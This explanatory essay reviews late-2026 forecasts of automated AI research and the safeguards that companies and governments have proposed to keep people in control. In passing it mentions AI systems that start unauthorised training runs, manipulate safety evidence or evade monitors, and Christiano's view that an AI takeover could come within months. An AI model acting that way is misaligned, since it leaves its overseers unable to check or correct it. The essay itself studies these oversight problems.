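The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 correctly expected coding and debugging to be automated first. Agents took over much of that work within about two years.

There was much less agreement about what would follow. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a day and a half of closed discussions with people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that those with strong views formed two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. They kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

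- In an explosion, AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and more, and each bottleneck soon gives way. Human involvement falls towards zero.
- In a fizzle, AI also does more and more of the research, but the results aren't good enough to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off early.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI automates some activities and never manages others, so people stay closely involved and set the pace.
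- In an expanding pie, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast with people still at its centre.

The camps argued mostly about speed, but in these scenarios speed and human involvement can vary independently. People could have little part in research that is barely advancing, as in a fizzle, or remain central to research that is advancing quickly, as in an expanding pie.

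New data did little to settle the argument between people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress, because each side could explain away whatever didn't fit. At the time, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automated more tasks, those expecting fast progress took it as a sign that the pace would continue. The others replied that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only meant reaching the next bottleneck sooner. If nobody has met a bottleneck, it may not exist, or research may not have got far enough to reach it.

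Toner and colleagues still thought some evidence would help. They described AI R&D as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. Full automation requires the top rung, and there may be little sign of progress there until shortly before AI reaches it. But forecasters can measure how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. The workshop knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. *TasteVal* and *TASTE* have since begun to fill that gap. They found that models beat experts at choosing experiments on a set problem but judged proposals at or near chance. This evidence suggests that AI has reached part of the third rung and little of the fourth.

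Companies could report other indicators, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, or what fraction of improvements an AI would deserve first authorship for. The most useful indicator for forecasting human control may be whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. The "meta-work" of monitoring agents at Anthropic is an early example, and it fits the expanding pie, though it would stop fitting if agents took over the monitoring too.

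### From May to November 2026

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he had "reluctantly" put the chance that AI R&D with no human involvement would be possible by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably with a small model first. He based this mainly on public evidence. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. The best score on MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, had risen from 16.9 to 64.4 percent in sixteen months. Investors were also funding efforts to automate AI research, and one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million to do so.

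These are mostly tests of engineering, and Clark says it isn't yet clear how much of the research AI can automate. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against a human champion that became famous for its originality, known as Move 37. Clark finds it mildly discouraging that no more impressive flash of insight has replaced it as the standard example ten years later. He keeps his forecast despite these doubts because he thinks AI could improve itself without radical ideas, though more slowly.

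OpenAI has set targets instead of giving probabilities. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced the intern on schedule and said it was making strong progress towards the researcher. But OpenAI itself defined the intern and judged whether it had met that definition, and it can do the same for the researcher in 2028. Anthropic gave no date in June, writing only that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

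Many forecasts then changed at once. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra wrote the next day that if such acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that researchers will get more and more of a boost as models improve, and she considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), though, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads her word "naive" as acknowledging that the extrapolation is oversimplified. Her one-year figure follows from a simple assumption, so it shouldn't be quoted as her best guess.

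In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

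They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up further automation, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is their reading of METR's report.

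These methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Nearly all of it describes Anthropic, and METR's report, which influenced the forecasters most, has most of its key evidence redacted. The February date is especially fragile. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November. To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which it happened, which amounts to assuming the speedup was certain. If METR's findings were five times as likely with a real speedup as without one, someone who started at 4 percent should have moved only to about 17 percent. Such a surprise can also mean the model is wrong. The forecasters looked for a fault but reached no strong conclusions.

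In the typical history that passes the filter, AI also had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. *TasteVal* makes that assumption believable for choosing experiments, but it is hard to reconcile with *TASTE* or with the models that searched for lucky results in Epoch AI's experiment.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027, but probably will not.

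| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its successor unaided | at least 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 (target) |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if acceleration compounds | within a year (naive extrapolation) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI-only research beats human-only research | likely in 2027 |
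| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI-only research beats human-only research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | possible within 6–12 months |

Clark and the AI Futures Project disagree by more than their dates suggest. The event Clark forecasts is probably easier to achieve, because an AI could build a successor unaided and still do it worse than people would. His date is still later, though he wrote six months before METR's report.

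### Extending the automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude leads, which is simpler for forecasters to extrapolate. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be "plausibly near full automation" by the end of that year.

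In the two best-known readings, the share of the work that Claude leads was about 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A straight line through them rises about 4.2 points a month, reaching 50 percent in February 2027 and 90 percent in late November 2027.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve instead, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. The formula is

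share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where t is time and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. On such a curve, the odds grow by a constant factor, where the odds are the share that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't. They went from 1:99 to 26:74, a 35-fold increase in six months, or a factor of about 1.8 each month. At that rate they reach 1:1, or 50 percent, in early October 2026 and 9:1, or 90 percent, around the end of January 2027.

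A third curve, a logistic with a ceiling of 40 percent, fits both points as exactly as the others do. AI's share of the work it leads would stay below that ceiling if the rest needs judgement AI lacks, or if people keep finding new things to do.

| Curve through both readings | Share in November 2026 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 39% | February 2027 | late November 2027 |
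| Logistic, up to 100% | 67% | October 2026 | end of January 2027 |
| Logistic, up to 40% | 38% | never | never |

Two readings aren't enough to show which of these curves is right, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and so fits both readings exactly. A November reading would help to confirm or rule out the fast logistic curve, but it would not separate the straight line from the curve that is about to level off, because they differ by only one percentage point that month. Telling those two apart would take until about February, when the line has reached 51 percent and the other curve has leveled off just under 40 percent.

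The forecasts also depend on the starting value, which Anthropic reported only as less than 1 percent for February. On a logistic curve, growing from a tiny share to a slightly larger one takes a long time, so a lower starting value implies a steeper curve. If the true value was 0.1 percent, the logistic curve passes 90 percent in late November 2026, two months earlier than before, while the straight line hardly moves. If the judging model also slightly overestimated the share in August and the true share was 21 percent, the straight line does not reach 90 percent until the spring of 2028.

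Anthropic's chart shows how the shares at each automation level changed over time, so Lifland's team and Todd had more than two points to extrapolate from. But more points from the early part of a curve are still little help in predicting where it will level off. All these extrapolations also assume that companies carry on as they are. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow the pace.

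Even a reliable date for reaching 90 percent would not show when people lose control, because people still supervise AI-led work. A company could keep meaningful control with all its research at AL4, or lose it at 30 percent if that share included the reward signals and nobody read them. The share at AL5, where AI works without people, was zero in August. A logistic curve can't pass through zero, so the index provides no trend for estimating when human involvement will end.

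### Reasons to expect later dates

Tadepalli (2026), who had at first endorsed METR's findings, wrote the most detailed reply to the November forecasts, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He makes several objections but doesn't dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion in general, since his own simulations, described earlier, produce one about half the time.

He first argues that evidence about AI research may not apply to other fields. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to become an expert in law or manufacturing, and METR studied only AI research. At the CSET workshop, some participants thought it self-evident that skill at AI R&D would carry over to other fields, while others expected each field to need its own costly data. This is a good objection to forecasts of superintelligence, but it gives little reason to expect humans to keep control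 over AI design for longer, because people could become unnecessary for designing AI systems long before any AI could run a factory.

His second objection does bear on AI design. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental computing from its usual level would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He expects experimental computing to be roughly as important as AI's help to researchers. If Anthropic's pace has risen 1.9-fold, though, that doubling leaves a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included all developers' models, the doubling would explain most of the rise, leaving a factor of about 1.1. He adds that a company whose researchers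 get a boost from AI has reason to give them more computing power for experiments, so some of the extra computing may be an indirect effect of AI.

He also thinks the uplift that Anthropic's staff report can't be right. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its frontier models. The number is so extreme because a faster researcher is worth much more than extra colleagues, who duplicate each other's work. It fits a rule in which output grows with the square root of headcount:

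equivalent speedup = √(1 / share of researchers kept)

Keeping 2 percent of the researchers corresponds to a speedup of √50, or about 7. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, losing 40 percent of the headcount corresponds to a speedup of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3. Tadepalli estimates that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

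This is better evidence than an emoji poll because people have to say what they would trade. But GPT-5.2 was already a strong model, with a time horizon of about six hours, so the answers measure only what later models added and leave out any earlier gains from AI. The answers also come from OpenAI, while METR's acceleration figure comes from Anthropic. Still, the gap between an uplift of 1.3 and one of 12 is so large that the difference in baseline is unlikely to explain all of it.

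Tadepalli's other piece of evidence is Google DeepMind. Many people, including him, had expected it to stay behind OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies had what they believed were better internal models. Its Gemini 4 models have since caught up on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Google DeepMind might have caught up through more computing power or better data, but that would support Tadepalli's point that these still matter a great deal.

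The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical in a broader way. They regard AI as a "normal technology" and compare it to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and institutions learned to use them and stayed in charge of them. In their view, the work that remains after each round of automation matters most, and people do it. Toner and colleagues adapted their charts of the Amdahl's-law and expanding-pie models from a post by Kapoor.

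The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, where adoption is slow. AI companies are the least typical case. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers at these companies know the models' strengths and weaknesses better than anyone, and that the companies develop models with their own work in mind. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months, which is very fast for any technology in any institution.

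In a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan agreed that it would be "really strong evidence" against his view if companies were rapidly deferring to AI systems across broad areas, with AIs working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant amounts of money. Cotra worried that such evidence might arrive late. Companies could use AI mainly to speed up AI and chip research, earn just enough to keep going, and put off products such as a good personal assistant until the AI was much more capable. AI would then look like a normal technology to outsiders right up to the end. The signs would appear earlier inside the companies, so outsiders could test the two views against each other if they had access to company records.

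### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most AI forecasters have recently underestimated progress, although people who expect a lot from technology soon have often been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

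| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
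| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Skilled forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* notes that Cotra came third among more than 400 participants in a survey of forecasts for AI in 2025. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within seven weeks she thought the forecast was much too conservative. That spring, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

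Moving every current forecast earlier to allow for this would overcorrect those from forecasters who have already adjusted for their mistakes. The misses are also less independent than they look. Todd traces many of his own to a single uncertainty. Nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend lasted, and everything that depended on it happened earlier than he had forecast. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. On a curve that starts slowly, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so low scores can hide steady progress. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

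*AI 2027* did comparatively well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. The scenario was meant as the single most likely course of events, though its authors' median expectation was somewhat later. Lifland and colleagues now say that AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. So the scenario predicted a slightly too fast pace for events overall and, if METR is right, too slow a pace for the work inside one AI company.

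Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their errors were mostly about what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it. People will stop being needed in AI R&D only if AI becomes able to do the work and a company decides to rely on it. Forecasters have repeatedly expected advances in ability to come later than they did, but none of the forecasts Todd scored was about when a company would make that decision.

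## What companies and governments have committed to keep in human hands

Companies mostly decide for themselves when to rely on AI for AI R&D, so how long people stay in control depends partly on what companies have promised and what governments require. The proposals and promises so far range from a one-sentence principle to long corporate policies, and few would stop a company that wanted to go ahead.

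### The red line and four minimum safeguards

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Requiring assistance rules out work at AL5, where AI needs no human help, but requiring approval rules out much less. The researcher who approved the lenient grader did so explicitly and was running the project, so she did not cross the red line.

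Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, acknowledge that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they proposed four safeguards for AI developers:

- Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even as AI takes over those processes.
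- Be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
- Secure their critical software against theft by outsiders, staff and AI systems.

The first two should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Under the square-root rule that Tadepalli used, losing half the staff would slow work by a factor of about 1.4. Most estimates of how much agents speed up researchers are higher, so Anthropic has probably passed this point, and OpenAI may have too.

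The other two safeguards can come later, but should be in place before agents are able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a few people with generic technical skills.

The first safeguard, and the most important for control, is that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. OpenAI staff who have one copy of a model review code written by another copy would need such a reason wherever the code affects safety. But nobody checks whether companies meet these standards, and nothing happens if they don't. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also expected most of the practices to take over two years to prepare, so a company that started when the paper appeared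 in April 2025 would not have them ready until after April 2027.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in early December. In November, the company told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. It now plans to do five things:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
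- keep complete logs of critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly with interpretability
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together
- publish risk reports on the results, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

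The logs would probably help most to preserve human control, because people can't reverse a change that nobody recorded. But none of the five measures reserves any decision for people. Anthropic could let agents design the next model's reward signals and let other agents search the logs, and still follow its plan. The policy refers to the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap for details, and describes the roadmap's aims as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

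Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models were not trained with dangerous goals, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that promises less. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

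The current policy commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither situation is likely to arise often. The first requires a clear lead, and Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second cannot arise if even one competitor with such a model is unable to make a strong safety case. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

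### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and how to act on them. At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Outside experts can also review the substance of a risk report. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. METR, for example, published its review of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right.

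The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, can require the company to arrange an outside review, though that review may be private. Anthropic must also arrange one whenever a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Read literally, this second rule would not yet apply, because Anthropic based its November decision on future models and its overall pace, not on any current model. The Trust could still ask for a review, and the company's separate plan for what to do at the threshold also includes one. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

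Anthropic can also change the rules if its board approves after consulting the Trust. The company revised its definition of the acceleration threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down, even if progress would be dramatically slower without it. AI could therefore take over most of the research without meeting this part of the threshold.

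If Anthropic breaks the policy, it must investigate and correct the breach, and tell the board if it involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" also tell the public. The policy contains no penalty imposed by anyone outside the company.

State law makes companies' safety commitments slightly more enforceable. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic deals with such laws in separate documents, so a promise that appears only in its scaling policy may not be enforceable in this way. The maximum fine is also small relative to the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

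### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar voluntary frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the firmest promise to stop, but it applies very late.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed threshold | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress is substantially faster than in the past |
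| Ability threshold | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | A superhuman AI research scientist | AI could replace any team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Response | Security research, logs, assessments and outside review | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
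| Exception | Delays depend on what competitors do | Can relax safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly risky model without them | Adoption may depend on other companies |

A company moving at the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic would be close to Anthropic's speed threshold but far from OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup. So OpenAI could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research before its promise to halt applied. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before large-scale internal use, which is more relevant to control because a model can influence its successor without being released.

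In 2025, Google DeepMind described the danger as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", as quoted by Clymer and colleagues. That wording fits a thief or a reckless developer better than it fits a careful company whose staff no longer understand their own training pipeline. Under both frameworks, the company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold.

### What Anthropic told investors

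Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. In it, the company says that it is considering requiring human approval for some research decisions, and that it does not expect fully autonomous AI development to be safe. This comes closer to reserving decisions for people than anything in the scaling policy, but it is not a commitment. Although securities law gives investors some recourse if a filing misleads them, it does not require Anthropic to adopt the approvals.

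The filing also describes a business that depends on automation. Mowshowitz reads its core plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. So the company has told the same investors that full autonomy would probably be unsafe and that it must not fall behind in automating its research. A human approval step would be most valuable when it delayed a profitable model, which is also when it would be hardest to keep. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

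### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did so to a limited extent. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (its learned parameters) and better alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

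Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps achieve:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

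The project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is so short because researchers and agents will keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the delayed run will use those improvements. OpenAI's records from August show a similar effect, since most of the computing power freed by its restrictions went to other models.

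These are medians from very uncertain simulations by people who want a much longer slowdown. They also measure something that was not Anthropic's main reason for the delay. If the six weeks greatly improve protection against theft, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The wait does more for control because it puts time between building a model and letting it help design the next one. If a new model arrived every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep agents on the previous model for about a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait would keep them a full generation behind. But two weeks is short for a serious review, given that METR took 113 days to publish its judgement on Anthropic's July models.

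Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because making AI safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that.

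Until such a law exists, the delay and the wait are voluntary. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might notice a breach, but the company could end either measure without penalty. OpenAI's restraint is no easier to enforce. Its leaders wrote on 30 November that they had paused training and evaluation of their top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier.

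### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits in advance. On 22 November, he published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99, about the level of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's private code, corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token. At 0.76, where OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, it is 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly even odds, though he doesn't know what they will be.

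*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal, under which companies would commit not to cross a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The idea is attractive for control because it ties progress to people's ability to see what models are doing. It also works no matter how much of the research AI does.

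Comparing companies is difficult, though, because they split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word. A total loss of 100 on a passage averages 1.0 per token if the developer splits the passage into 100 tokens but 0.77 if it uses 130, even though the predictions are equally good. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, they are that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, that companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a limit would push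 them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary also gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in that period.

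Pachocki had pointed out this weakness himself and proposed using other measurements as well. Kaplan wants those to cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are much more directly related to human control than loss is, but they are harder to measure.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that companies could also keep discovering better training methods that a limit stopped them from using. Models could then improve very suddenly if the limit ended or a company broke it. Larsen et al. still favour a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's proposal does not name a third party or specify a penalty for breaking the limit.

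### The employees' letter and proposals for human sign-off

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't bind the signatories' employers, but it is evidence that many people who do this work don't think their companies can slow down safely on their own.

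Governments have committed to little so far. Sam Altman describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as an agreement by AI companies to establish standards and best practices. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. No government appears to require a person to approve any step in AI R&D. Anthropic's October roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

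One option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work would count toward such a limit. Their definition deliberately includes too much rather than too little, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work as safety research. Chip use is fairly easy to audit, but limiting it wouldn't keep any particular decision with people, since a company could stay within the limit while agents ran everything.

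*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for keeping decisions with people. An AI that does research would work in a closed environment and could affect the outside world only through a gateway, ordinary software that logs every action and can block it. Before each project, people would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work would go ahead at full speed, but anything hard to reverse, including changes to training or to the tests for the next model, would need a written case and human approval. People would also have to approve the creation or promotion of every successor model.

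A monitor from the same company would check every action, and a second monitor from a different AI company would check every non-routine action and a sample of the rest. Either monitor could freeze a run, but only a person on an independent review panel could restart it, so the company's managers could not overrule the monitors. The panel would report to a government body.

This proposal specifies who checks and what happens after a warning, while under most of the companies' promises the companies decide both. It would also have covered the lenient grader, since changing a reward signal changes the training process. The researcher would have needed a written case, though an agent could have written it and she could have approved it just as carelessly. The plan also needs a law to create the government body and probably to make companies admit a competitor's monitor. Ginns and colleagues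 tested their structure against five hypothetical incidents, and it stopped three before they took effect. That is encouraging, but nobody has tried the structure in a company.

### Critics of the companies' promises

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that these promises do not amount to a plan to keep people in charge. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most AI development, while people only read AI-written reports on experiments that AI has run. She cites the companies' own statements, including OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated researcher and Anthropic's remark that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". She thinks people outside the industry would try to stop this if they understood it.

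Piper is right that the work is moving to AI, but people could still keep some of the decisions. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and a company could let AI do all the research and still have people approve each successor. But in Piper's scenario, a research chief has barely finished one AI-written report on a new model when the next arrives. The chief could sign every report without understanding any of them, and most of the promises would allow it. Clymer and colleagues' first safeguard would rule this out because it requires developers to understand the safety-critical details, but no company is bound by it.

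Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would cost it less than its competitors. Large companies can also afford licensed testing more easily than small ones.

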